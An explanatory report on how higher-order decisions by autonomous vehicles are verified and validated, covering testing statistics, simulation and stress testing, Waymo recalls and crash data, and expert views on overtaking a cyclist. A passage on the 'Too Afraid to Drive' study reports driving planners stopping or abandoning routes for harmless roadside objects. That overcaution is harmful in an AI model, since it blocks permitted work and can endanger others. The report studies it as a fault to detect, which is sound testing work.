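# Trust, verification and validation for higher-order decisions by autonomous vehicles working alongside humans

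## What a higher-order decision is and what it means to check one

An autonomous vehicle receives a goal and works out for itself how to reach it. The term covers driverless taxis, cargo trucks, drones, boats and planetary rovers. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) distinguishes autonomous machines from automated ones by their surroundings. A factory robot may run all day without human help, but its owners control the conditions around it so tightly that they can predict everything it will do. Nobody controls a public road or a disaster area that tightly, so a vehicle there has to decide which traffic rule applies, whether its original route still makes sense, and when to ask a human. These choices about what to do, rather than how to move, are higher-order decisions.

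Suppose an uncrewed truck is carrying medical supplies to a field clinic forty kilometres away, and its route crosses a river on a low bridge. When the truck reaches the bridge, water is running over the deck. The truck can wait for the river to fall, detour to a higher bridge two hours away, turn back to the depot, or ask the dispatcher. It can also drive on, which would be safe in shallow, still water but disastrous in a strong current. The right choice depends on things other than steering skill: how deep the water is and whether it is rising, how badly the clinic needs the cargo, whether the detour road will bear a loaded truck, and whether the dispatcher has information that the truck lacks.

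### The layers of a driving decision

Engineers commonly split driving into layers. The review *Automated and Connected Driving* (2024) describes three kinds of planning. Mission planning finds a route from the present position to the destination. Behavioural planning decides how to act in the current situation, given the traffic rules and other road users. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) places lane changes, overtaking, merging and crossing junctions in this layer. Motion planning plots a collision-free path for the next few moments. Control, the layer below these, compares the actual speed and steering angle with the desired ones and keeps correcting the difference.

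At the bridge, choosing between the detour and the depot belongs to the mission planning layer. Stopping short of the water and letting an oncoming van reverse out first belong to the behaviour layer. The curve the truck follows onto the verge belongs to the motion layer, and the brake pressure on wet gravel belongs to the control layer. Decisions in the top two layers, mission planning and behaviour, are higher-order. Asking for help is also a higher-order decision, although the usual scheme has no layer for it.

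The upper layers also differ from the lower ones in their mathematics. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) describes higher-level driving decisions as jumps between discrete states, while execution takes place in a continuous space. This matters for checking because a continuous value can be slightly wrong, whereas a choice between taking a detour and driving into a river cannot. If the brake pressure is slightly too low, the vehicle takes slightly longer to stop, and the controller corrects the pressure a fraction of a second later.

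### Perceive, reason, select

Sorting decisions by layer shows how far-reaching a choice is, but a scheme from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that advises the US government, is more useful for working out how a choice went wrong. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, describe three stages in which the machine perceives, reasons, and selects a course of action. They deliberately avoid the word "decide" for the last stage because the machine also makes decisions in the earlier ones. For example, software has to determine whether a sensor reading means that anything is there, what it is, and how many there are. The results go into a world model, the vehicle's internal record of its surroundings, its own state and its task.

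Suppose the truck ends up in the river. It may have mistaken the water for wet asphalt, which is flawed perception. It may have recognised the water but wrongly concluded that it was shallow, which is poor reasoning. Or the world model may have correctly included the deep water and the weak bridge, but the software still ranked punctual delivery above keeping the truck. Sparrow and colleagues reserve the term "bad choice" for this last case, where the selection conflicts with the mission's goals despite a sound understanding of the world. The world model may also have been incomplete, which they distinguish from being wrong. Every entry may be true, but if the model omits rainfall upstream, no algorithm using it could have foreseen the river's rise.

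An observer on the bank could not tell these apart. Sparrow and colleagues drew up a similar list of possible explanations for the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, after early reports that the car had detected her and taken no evasive action. The software might have classed her as something harmless, like a plastic bag, or misjudged where she was in relation to the road. It might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have identified the danger and left the response to the safety driver, because such alarms were so often false. They wrote before the investigators had finished, and they called the list speculative. It shows how many different repairs one crash could call for, and why they think testers need instruments inside the decision software as well as a record of what the vehicle did. They also concede that decisions by some kinds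 of AI, and many human decisions, do not divide cleanly into the three stages.

Recall filings by the robotaxi company Waymo include newer cases, one of them very similar to that of the invented truck. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car met a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. The car detected potentially untraversable water and proceeded at reduced speed, according to Waymo's account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported, and nobody was hurt. The car evidently perceived the hazard, so the failure came after that. Waymo left the filing's field for the cause blank, but the software may have judged the water passable, or it may have ranked slowing down above stopping.

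The company explained more about its school-bus recall of December 2025 in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Cars that were stopped or stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights set off again too early. A software release of 20 August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted what other road users meant to do, and in some encounters the software now inferred that the car was in the bus's way. An older feature, which keeps the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles, then made the car move. The new error was therefore in reasoning, but the repair, or at least the part that Waymo describes, was to selection, where staying stopped for the school bus now takes priority over getting out of the way. The company's July 2026 filing on cars that drove at speed into freeway construction zones, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists two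 possible causes, joined by "and/or": wrong priorities among hazards and failure to recognise the zone.

### Verification and validation

Verification shows that a system meets its stated requirements, while validation shows that both the requirements and the system are right for the actual use. In its systems engineering guidance, NASA expresses verification as the question "Was the end product realized right?" and validation as "Was the right end product realized?" Verification tests usually take place under controlled conditions and check the product against a list of requirements. Validation tests involve typical users and realistic conditions, and check the product against the concept of operations, which describes how people will use it.

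Suppose the truck is required to stop before any water deeper than thirty centimetres and to cross anything shallower. Testers flood a track to ten, twenty, forty and sixty centimetres, and the truck responds correctly each time, so it passes verification. At the real bridge, the water over the deck is only twenty centimetres deep but fast enough to push a truck sideways. The truck starts to cross, as required, and is swept into the river. The software met its specification, but the specification did not account for the current.

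A truck can also fail verification but pass validation. Suppose a badly calibrated sensor makes it stop at fifteen centimetres, which violates its specification. The dispatchers never notice, because the detours are short, the clinic gets its supplies, and no truck is lost.

Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011), in a talk to a systems-engineering symposium, applied both words to the requirements as well as to the product, which gives four questions. For the truck they come out like this:

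| | The requirement | The truck |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Is the rule correct and complete as written? (Thirty centimetres measured where, and how?) | Does objective evidence show that the truck stops where the rule demands? |
| Validation | Does a limit on depth express what the dispatcher and the clinic need? | Do ordinary dispatchers, in real floods, get the cargo through safely? |

Much of the difficulty with higher-order decisions lies in writing the requirements. When a person drove the truck, nobody had to write down how to judge the flooded bridge, because the driver could rely on training and common sense. Leahy and colleagues observe that we expect human decision-makers to do what is "reasonable", and that this is very hard to turn into requirements for a machine. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes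 the same problem in military programmes, where requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, subjective or untestable. "Stop at thirty centimetres" is easy to test but wrong, as the bridge example shows, and replacing it with "respond sensibly to a flooded crossing" gives a correct requirement that no one can test.

### Who has to decide

Most autonomous vehicles still have humans around them, in several roles. A supervisor watches and may step in at any time, like a dispatcher with a dozen trucks on her screen. A fallback driver sits in the vehicle, or at its controls, and takes over when the vehicle asks or fails. A remote assistant gives a driverless vehicle information or advice from elsewhere but does not drive it. She might look at the truck's camera picture and report that the water is moving. A teammate has his own task but shares a goal with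 the vehicle, as an army engineer inspecting bridges along the same river would if he and the truck were both working to keep the clinic supplied.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) names three forms of human-robot teamwork: supervisory control, shared decision-making, and independent collaboration, in which each party does its own job and passes on what it learns. One team can move through all three in an afternoon. The dispatcher supervises until the truck stops at the water, shares the decision when it prompts her about the detour, and may then turn to other work while it drives.

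For road vehicles, the driving automation levels set by the standards body SAE International partly settle who must decide. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the human must watch the road throughout and remains responsible for every judgement. At Level 3, the human may look away but must take over when the car signals. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes Level 4 as requiring no human takeover. The system handles failures and brings itself to a safe stop, but it operates only within set areas or conditions. Level 5 has no such limits.

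Assigning a duty through an automation level does not ensure that anyone can perform it. Sparrow and colleagues discuss two crashes in which Tesla cars under partial automation ran into stationary fire trucks. They infer from press reports and the manual that the radar gave so many false alarms for stationary objects that the system ignored such objects and left the driver to respond to them. Both drivers were distracted. Even a Level 4 car does not necessarily decide alone, since it may consult a remote assistant.

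A vehicle's operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and hours for which engineers designed it. If the truck's domain excludes standing water, the flood has put it outside its domain mid-journey, and it has to detect that before it can respond sensibly. The alternative is to keep the vehicle away from floods. On the day of the April flood, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could operate, using weather controls and map changes to exclude places and times with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. These restrictions don't change how a car decides what to do when it reaches water, but they leave more of the decision to people who read forecasts.

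By November 2026 those people were deciding for a whole region. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that several Waymo taxis stalled on San Francisco streets in heavy rain, and that the company suspended its Bay Area service before the next storms arrived. The article gives no cause for the stalls, so it doesn't show that the software had become too cautious. Still, a car that stops in a traffic lane during a flood can block an ambulance, and anyone who tunes a vehicle to avoid water has to consider that risk too.

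How much a human leaves to the vehicle depends partly on trust, which is distinct from trustworthiness and reliance. Trust is the person's expectation that the vehicle will do what is needed when the outcome affects her. Trustworthiness is how far the vehicle deserves that expectation. Reliance is whether the person lets the vehicle decide or steps in. These can easily differ. A dispatcher may doubt the truck's judgement of water but rely on it because eleven other trucks need her attention, while another may trust it completely and still check every crossing because her employer demands it. A truck that deserves trust on a dry motorway may deserve very little at a river, so designers aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the vehicle can do in the situation at hand.

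### Why these decisions are hard to check

Context is one source of difficulty, because whether a manoeuvre is right can depend on what a scene means as well as on where the objects in it are. A man waving at the truck from the far bank might be warning it off or calling it across. Leahy and colleagues extend the idea of a vehicle's environment to include legal, ethical and social factors. They add that nobody yet has a clear way to verify that a machine's internal representation of these factors matches the world.

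Engineers can examine an autonomous truck's route before it leaves the depot, but the plan may change on the way. A detour that the truck works out at a bridge did not exist when engineers approved the software, and it may use a road that no tester considered. Sparrow and colleagues stress that such systems construct possible courses of action instead of picking from a fixed list. The number of combinations of inputs, memory, mission and action then grows beyond what testers could cover, a problem known as state-space explosion.

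A vehicle and a human who share a decision can fail in ways that neither would alone. Suppose the truck sets off for the higher bridge while the army engineer, who has found a safe ford, drives down to guide it across. Either plan would have delivered the medicine, but together they fail, and Sparrow and colleagues point out that a tester may be unable to trace such a failure to the human or the machine. NTSB investigators found that on 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. If tested by itself and given the correct answer, the car would probably have passed. Methods for testing the human and vehicle together are less advanced, and the Department of Defense describes its own models and measures of human–autonomy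 teaming as not yet comprehensive or mature.

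## What testing and simulation can show about rare decisions

Testers can check simple functions by putting the vehicle in the relevant situation many times and counting its mistakes. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of anti-lock brakes, where the software compares one well-understood sensor reading with a threshold, so testers can step through the whole range of readings. A vehicle that builds a world model and works out its own options can meet far too many situations for testers to cover them all.

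Testers might describe the scene of the truck at the flooded bridge by ten water depths, five current speeds, three trends (rising, steady, falling), three light levels, four kinds of weather, three degrees of urgency at the clinic, four conditions of the detour road, five fuel levels, and whether the dispatcher is at her desk. That makes 216,000 scenes, which would take five months to test at one a minute. If events can also take any of four turns at each of ten moments while the truck waits, every scene has about a million continuations, and the total passes 200 billion. This growth is called the state-space explosion. The real number is larger still, because the truck's choice also depends on what it has in memory, and software that keeps learning after release can reach states that nobody could list beforehand.

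Adding a human partner multiplies the total again. If the dispatcher can stay silent, confirm or countermand at each of the ten moments, there are 59,049 possible sequences, and any of them can accompany any of the 200 billion developments at the river. Her timing matters too, since "go ahead" may be good advice at noon and bad advice two minutes later. Sparrow and colleagues estimate that timing effects and human psychology add orders of magnitude to the work of showing that a team is safe.

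Engineers don't test every combination of conditions in a complicated system. They test a sample and draw conclusions about the rest, usually choosing the sample in one of two ways. One is the design of experiments, in which they spread a few tests across the range and calculate the results in between. This works well for braking distance, which changes gradually with speed, but poorly for decisions. A truck deciding whether to cross water may wait at one depth and at a slightly greater depth, yet cross at a depth in between because of a quirk in how it classifies reflections.

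The other way is random sampling, which can handle quirks, but the test situations must occur in the same proportions as the vehicle will meet in use. Sparrow and colleagues argue that these proportions are likely to be unknown for autonomous systems, even when no enemy is creating the situations. No one has figures for how often fast water coincides with a weak detour bridge and a dispatcher who is on the phone. The vehicle's own choices also change the proportions. For example, a truck that readily takes detours will spend more time on minor roads.

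### The zero-failure calculation

Even with a perfectly fair sample, rare failures demand a lot of testing. Let *p* be the failure rate that testers want to rule out. If the truck really went wrong with probability *p* at each encounter, and the encounters were independent, it would get through *n* of them without a mistake with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want confidence *C* choose *n* large enough that such a lucky run has a probability of at most 1 − *C*:

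(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *C*

Taking logarithms of both sides, and using the fact that ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small, gives

*n* ≈ −ln(1 − *C*) / *p*

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is very nearly 3, so the number of clean trials is three divided by the failure rate.

The best-known use of this calculation comes from the American research institute RAND. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on engineering.com, gives the inputs as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence. Dividing three by that death rate gives about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years of driving day and night at 25 mph. Other targets require much more driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) puts the range at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, and concludes that test-driving alone cannot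 supply sufficient evidence about deaths and injuries.

Testing looks more manageable for a single kind of decision. To show that a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus less than once in 10,000 encounters, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a failure. If the car fails once, they need about 47,000 encounters in total, with no second failure, to support the same claim. Even with an error rate of one in 10,000, a fleet that met a thousand stopped school buses a day would wrongly pass one about every ten days.

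The derivation also depends on the encounters being independent. Thirty thousand encounters with the same forty buses on the same streets provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent ones, because they keep testing the car on the same scenes. Large fleets don't solve this by themselves. Sparrow and colleagues warn that machines with the same design and training are likely to share failure modes and may fail simultaneously. For example, a thousand copies of one program may all make the same decision at a flooded underpass, where human drivers' decisions would vary.

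The calculation assumes one vehicle with one fixed failure rate, so strictly speaking each software update resets the count to zero. A fleet that meets 1,000 stopped school buses a week and receives new software every six weeks would collect 6,000 encounters per release. Even if it handled every one correctly, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, they would have to keep the software unchanged for thirty weeks without a failure.

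Developers can sometimes reasonably carry old evidence over when an update does not touch the decision in question, as when it changes the music player. But the update behind Waymo's school-bus recall caused the problem through an older feature, so an engineer who looked only at which feature had changed could have kept the old count in good faith and been wrong. Rerunning recorded encounters with the new software is a quicker check than another thirty weeks of driving, though it covers only encounters that have already been recorded.

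### What fleet crash statistics show

Waymo (2026) reports that its vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, a distance that seemed out of reach in 2016. The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it doesn't complete RAND's test, which requires a record with no deaths and a vehicle that stays the same. Waymo pools the mileage from all its software releases because smaller portions would have less statistical power, and it considers the total still too small for a separate comparison of fatal crashes.

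There is plenty of data on less severe outcomes. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death was 95% lower, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The human figures come from police reports in the same areas. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, leaves out freeways, and raises the count of human injury crashes to allow for unreported ones.

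Outsiders have reached similar conclusions with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined about 50 million Waymo miles and, according to The Drive, found a crash rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that there is no such comparison for Waymo's competitors because companies must report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless miles.

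It is also disputed which human drivers Waymo should be compared with. A report by Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a higher rate of serious crashes than New York's existing for-hire vehicles, although they have fewer injury crashes overall. Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the claim is wrong. Waymo compares itself with all drivers, including drunk ones, and argues that no public data would support a comparison with taxi or ride-hailing drivers across a wide range of outcomes. Waymo has had only about three serious crashes, so a few more or fewer would change its rate a great deal.

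On the whole this is good evidence that replacing average drivers with Waymo's cars, on the streets where they operate, has prevented many injuries. It is much weaker evidence about any particular decision. Even the breakdown by type of crash shows how uneven the average is:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
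| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Secondary crash | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |

Front-to-rear crashes account for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The count includes every crash regardless of fault, so it doesn't separate crashes where another driver failed to stop from those where the Waymo braked for no good reason. Someone studying the decision to brake would have to read the individual reports.

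A wrong decision that rarely causes a crash is even harder to find in these figures. As a rough example with invented numbers, suppose the cars meet a stopped school bus once in 10,000 miles, wrongly pass one bus in fifty, and injure a child in one wrongful pass out of a thousand. Over 271 million miles, that makes about 27,000 encounters, 540 offences, and an even chance of a single injury. The overall injury rate would hardly change, even though the cars broke an important law in one encounter in fifty.

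Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* reports that when an Austin television station asked Waymo about the latest case of its cars wrongfully passing a stopped school bus, the company replied that its cars have twelve times fewer crashes with injuries to pedestrians than human drivers do. That may well be true, but the station had asked about school buses, and the relevant figure for that decision is the number of wrongful passes divided by the number of stopped buses encountered.

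Waymo's comparison also leaves out some crashes that its cars' decisions may have helped to cause. Police databases don't list vehicles that nothing touched, so, to match them, Waymo includes only crashes in which something hit its car. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an Understanding AI article based on 78 reports of crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, describes a driver who tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than fifteen feet. In this account only the other two vehicles collided, so Waymo would exclude the crash even if it had happened on a surface street. The comparison would also miss a driverless car that stops in front of an ambulance without causing a crash. When the total stood at 170 million miles, the journalist Hawkins reported that some safety advocates considered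 the data incomplete.

### Searching for failures in simulation

Rare failures can take a long time to appear on the road, and each one puts people at risk. Testers can search for them in simulation instead. Scenario-based testing starts with a situation and a set of parameters that can vary within it. For the bridge, these might be the water's depth, current speed and rate of rise, the fog, and the dispatcher's delay in answering. Each combination of parameter values defines one concrete run.

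Testers also need a score for how close the truck came to breaking a rule. If the rule is to stay out of dangerous water, the obvious score is the shortest distance, in metres, between the front wheels and the water's edge during the run. A truck that stops twelve metres short scores twelve, and one that enters the water scores zero or less. A computer can then compare two harmless runs by how close each came to breaking the rule, and search for worse runs similar to the closer one.

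The distance score works for control errors but is less helpful for choices. A truck that decides to wait will park at the same safe spot whether the decision was clear or very close. The planner's internal ratings provide a better score. If it rates waiting at 0.80 and crossing at 0.55, waiting leads by 0.25, and the search can look for settings that shrink the lead. Once the lead falls below zero, the truck crosses. The instruments that Sparrow and colleagues want inside the decision software could supply these ratings. They regard efficient searching for problem areas as one key to handling the state-space explosion, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

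A simple optimiser tries fifty random settings, keeps the few with the lowest scores, changes them slightly, and repeats. It may find a failure within a few hundred runs where random testing would need a million. But it tends to find the same failure repeatedly, with only small differences in details such as fog, so testers usually restart it from many different settings.

**Adaptive stress testing** extends the search to events that unfold over time. At every step, a reinforcement-learning program (one that learns by trial and reward) chooses what goes wrong next, such as a gust of rain, a missed sensor reading or a late reply from the dispatcher. It receives a large reward if the truck breaks the rule and a penalty if the run ends safely. The penalty is smaller the closer the truck came to failing. At every step the program also receives the logarithm of the probability of the event it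 chose, which is a small penalty for a common event and a large one for a rare event. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so adding their logarithms favours the most likely route to failure. Without this term, the program would soon learn to cause failures through extremely unlikely events, such as a boulder falling on the truck.

*Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and applied it to a prototype system that gives pilots instructions for avoiding other aircraft. The method found likely paths to near-collisions much more effectively than random simulation did. It gives engineers examples of failures to fix, but it doesn't measure how often the system will fail in service, because it deliberately chooses simulated conditions to cause failures.

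**Importance sampling** turns such deliberately unlucky runs into an estimate of the real rate. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in real use, and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator, where testers have made dangerous situations common. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the vehicle fails and 0 if it doesn't. After *n* runs the estimated failure rate is

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *I*(*xᵢ*) · *f*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)

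The more the simulator exaggerates how often a situation occurs, the less each failure in that situation counts. For example, the truck might fail only when the river rises fast and the dispatcher answers late. If the river rises fast at one crossing in a thousand and the dispatcher answers late one time in a hundred, the two coincide once in 100,000 crossings. In the simulator, testers make each happen half the time, so they coincide in a quarter of the runs. A thousand runs then contain about 250 coincidences, and if the truck fails in half of them, there are 125 failures. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.25, or 0.00004, so the estimated failure rate is 125 × 0.00004 / 1,000, or one in 200,000 crossings. With ordinary random sampling, a thousand runs would almost certainly have contained no failures.

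Feng and colleagues applied this idea to traffic in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, published in *Nature* in 2023. They used records of human driving to train simulated background vehicles to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. To make training efficient, they removed uneventful stretches from the data so that the program learned only from those moments. A real autonomous car then drove on test tracks among the simulated vehicles. The team reported that evaluation was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than with ordinary simulated traffic, without biasing the estimate. At that rate, 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000.

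The reduction in simulations depends on *f*(*x*), however, so the problem of unknown proportions remains. If dispatchers actually answer late one time in twenty, the estimate for the truck is five times too low, and running more simulations won't reveal the error. Recorded traffic gives a decent *f*(*x*) for lane changes on a busy highway, but there may be no useful record for a man waving from the far bank of a river. A search also can't find a failure that depends on a parameter missing from the simulator. If the simulator leaves out the current, as the thirty-centimetre rule does, the optimiser will classify shallow water as safe.

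All these methods also need the right definition of failure. If only collisions count, a vehicle that never moves scores best. In *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022), Wan and colleagues looked for excessive caution using fuzzing, a software security technique that feeds a program large numbers of altered inputs. They placed harmless objects near simulated roads and checked, roughly, that a car did not stop or abandon its route for something that was out of its way and would stay there. Their tool found nine previously unknown faults in the planners of open-source driving systems. Cardboard boxes or parked bicycles at the roadside could be enough to hold a car up. A needless stop can itself be dangerous on a fast road, so a test programme that counts only crashes as failures may lead designers to make vehicles too cautious to be safe.

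### One decision, three methods

Proof, simulation and physical tests have different weaknesses, so engineers can use them to check each other. Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, tried this on a robot that hands a table leg to a person. The robot has to decide whether its human partner is ready to take the leg, which is a small higher-order decision, although the robot isn't a vehicle. It holds out the leg and checks whether the person is looking at it, has a hand on it, and is pulling gently, and it should let go only if all three are true.

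The team set targets of 95% successful handovers for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory. The first attempts to measure the success rate gave very different results.

| Method | First result | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Proof on a simplified model | over 99.99% | 88.0% |
| Simulation | 80 of 100 | 439 of 500 (87.8%) |
| Ten volunteers, ten handovers each | 88 of 100 | no revision |

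The proof used probabilistic model checking, in which a program works through every possible course of events in a model and adds up the probabilities. The model left out the possibility that the robot would drop the leg. It also let the robot repeat its sensor readings for up to a hundred seconds, so a single bad reading hardly mattered. The simulator's rough physics made the robot drop the leg too often, in 20% of runs. When the team tested the real robot, it dropped the leg in three of a hundred pickups.

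In tests with volunteers, two handovers failed because the robot dropped the leg, seven because it didn't detect the person's pull, and three because its motion tracker briefly lost the leg. Webster and colleagues then adjusted the simulator to match these failures, put the measured rates into the formal model, and changed the model so that each sensor took one reading per handover. The proof then amounts to multiplying the probabilities that the pressure sensor works (0.929), the location sensor works (0.969), the grip holds (0.98) and no software fault occurs (0.998), which gives a 0.880 probability of a successful handover.

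The close agreement at the end is therefore less impressive than it looks. Two of the three figures depend on the third, and Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments alone would have given a similar success rate. A result of 88 successes in 100 trials is statistically compatible with a true rate between about 80% and 94%, which still rules out the factory target and meets the laboratory one. The disagreements were more useful, because they made the team look for causes that no single method had led them to consider.

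In one of 500 simulated runs, the robot's program crashed when its motion planner failed to respond in time and the high-level code had no instructions for that case. A fault that occurs once in 500 handovers has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100, so its absence from the experiments is weak evidence that the real robot is free of it. The fault may exist only in the simulator, but the team added it to the formal model as a precaution. In the experiments, people came within ten centimetres of the robot. No simulated person had done so, and the formal model could not represent distance.

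None of the three methods adequately tested the most important safety requirement, that the robot must not let go when the person is not ready. The experiments did not test it at all, because every volunteer was ready every time. The simulator's check counted a person as ready whenever the sensors reported it, so it could not detect a false report. The proof gave a 100% probability that the robot would meet the requirement, but its final model assumed that the sensors never mistake an unready person for a ready one. The team had set that error rate to zero because the experiments showed no such mistakes, but none were possible when every volunteer was ready.

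### How realistic are the simulated people and traffic?

The handover study simulated a person as a head and a hand with a pulling force. The team first set the minimum pull at five newtons, but the sensor missed fewer pulls than in the real trials, so they lowered the minimum by trial and error to one newton, where the failure rates matched. The simulated person therefore resembled the volunteers in those trials, who had practised until they succeeded three times in a row, and eight of whom worked in or studied robotics. A tired factory worker might pull differently, look away, or let go. The formal model has a setting for a person who loses interest, but the team left it at zero. They think such a model is extremely unlikely ever to capture human behaviour in full.

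Simulated road users can either replay recorded behaviour or react to the test vehicle. In a replay, they follow the paths they took in real life, which is realistic until the test vehicle does something new. If it brakes where the original driver did not, the recorded van behind it will drive through it. Simulated drivers that react avoid this problem, but their reactions depend on their programming or training data. Few will reproduce the behaviour of real drivers who may cut in front of a robotaxi because they expect it to give way.

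Reconstructed crashes avoid some of the guesswork, since the dangerous situation actually occurred. Waymo reports a study of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which researchers replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. The first result is less surprising, because a car that doesn't speed or run red lights will not start many of these crashes. Neither figure covers crashes that people avoid but a computer might cause, such as driving into a flood that a local driver would recognise, because these don't appear in records of human crashes.

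Physical machines can also fall short of their simulated versions. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a project on a spacecraft that grasps space debris. Engineers wrote twenty requirements, including some on where to grip and how much force to use, and tested them in simulation and on a physical test bench. Some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into hardware limits.

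For vehicles that ask humans for help, the simulated helper may be the least realistic part of the test. The easiest helper to program always answers correctly after two seconds. Tests with such a helper would not have reproduced the Austin case, in which a remote assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus did not have its signals on. A better model would need data on how often real assistants misread camera images, and whether they do so more often when they are hurried or when the car's question suggests an answer. Sparrow and colleagues found no theory that could give designers this information. They call for experiments early in development, with the actual operators or people very like them.

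## Contextual decisions and how to prove that the right rule is followed

Tests and simulations can try only some of the situations a vehicle might face. A mathematical proof can cover every situation that a model allows, but someone must first state the rule precisely enough for a computer to check whether the vehicle broke it. For contextual decisions, where the right choice depends on what a scene means, writing the rule is often harder than proving that the vehicle follows it.

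Traffic law contains exceptions, such as a police officer waving a driver through a red light. It also uses vague words like "careful", and its duties sometimes conflict. Mission orders have the same problems. If a truck is ordered to "deliver the medicine by noon and don't risk the truck" and reaches a flooded bridge, it may be unable to do both, and nothing in the order indicates which matters more. Leahy and colleagues explain that engineers have traditionally dealt with legality at design time, outside verification. When a vehicle makes its own choices, whether it acts legally depends on those choices, so engineers have to turn "drive legally" into specific behaviour that they can check.

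### Behind a cyclist on a double yellow line

*Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 experts on automated vehicles, twelve from academia and six from industry, whose expertise ranged from motion planning to law. The experts first described what a vehicle should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. They then watched a video of an everyday case in which duties conflict. A car taking its passenger to an important meeting comes up behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. Solid double yellow lines forbid crossing into the opposite lane, which is empty, but the car detects no safe passing zone.

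The team sorted the experts' general answers into thirteen kinds of reason, including legal compliance, safety, efficiency, comfort, fairness and local custom. The interviewers also asked what the road users in the video would do next, and some experts added what the car ought to do. Those who expected the car to stay behind the cyclist mostly cited the law and safety. Many who expected it to overtake thought the human would lose patience and take the wheel.

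Only one expert, the group's only specialist in law, said that the car *should* stay behind. Several others wanted it to overtake, arguing that a slow car disrupts traffic and frustrates its passenger, and that cyclists dislike having a car close behind them. The experts cited safety both as a reason to avoid a risky manoeuvre and as a reason to keep traffic flowing. They also made different assumptions about the law. One said that British drivers may overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph, so for him there might be no conflict.

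Suryana and colleagues condensed the answers into three guidelines. Safety always comes first. When strict compliance conflicts with legitimate values such as comfort or efficiency, the vehicle should prefer the pragmatic action if it fully maintains safety. The vehicle should obey the law by default and deviate only within tight limits, when a more important value requires it.

The condition in the second guideline is hard to apply. Entering the oncoming lane always adds some risk, so a strict reading would forbid all such overtaking, while a loose one would let the programmer decide what is safe enough. One expert similarly said that any car that had to avoid all risk might never move. A programmer needs a specific figure, such as the minimum length of clear road. Suppose the car drives at 18 metres per second (about 40 mph), the cyclist rides at nine, and the car has to gain 30 metres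 to get past. That takes 3.3 seconds, during which the car and an oncoming car at the same speed each cover 60 metres. The rule would therefore require at least 120 metres of clear road, plus a margin that somebody has to choose.

The interviews are good evidence that specialists disagree about a routine manoeuvre, but they are a weak basis for predicting what the public or a court would accept, because most of the experts came from three countries and only some volunteered a preference. The paper is also inconsistent about one expert, whom it counts among those who favour overtaking and later describes as an advocate of strict rule-following.

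*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral dissertation, puts the reasons of the people involved into machine-readable form. An extra layer of software scores the planner's candidate paths by how well they serve those reasons. In a scheme like this, a path that breaks the law can be chosen if it scores well enough in other respects. Guaranteeing that the car will never take such a path requires a rule that no score can outweigh.

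### Writing a traffic rule as a formula

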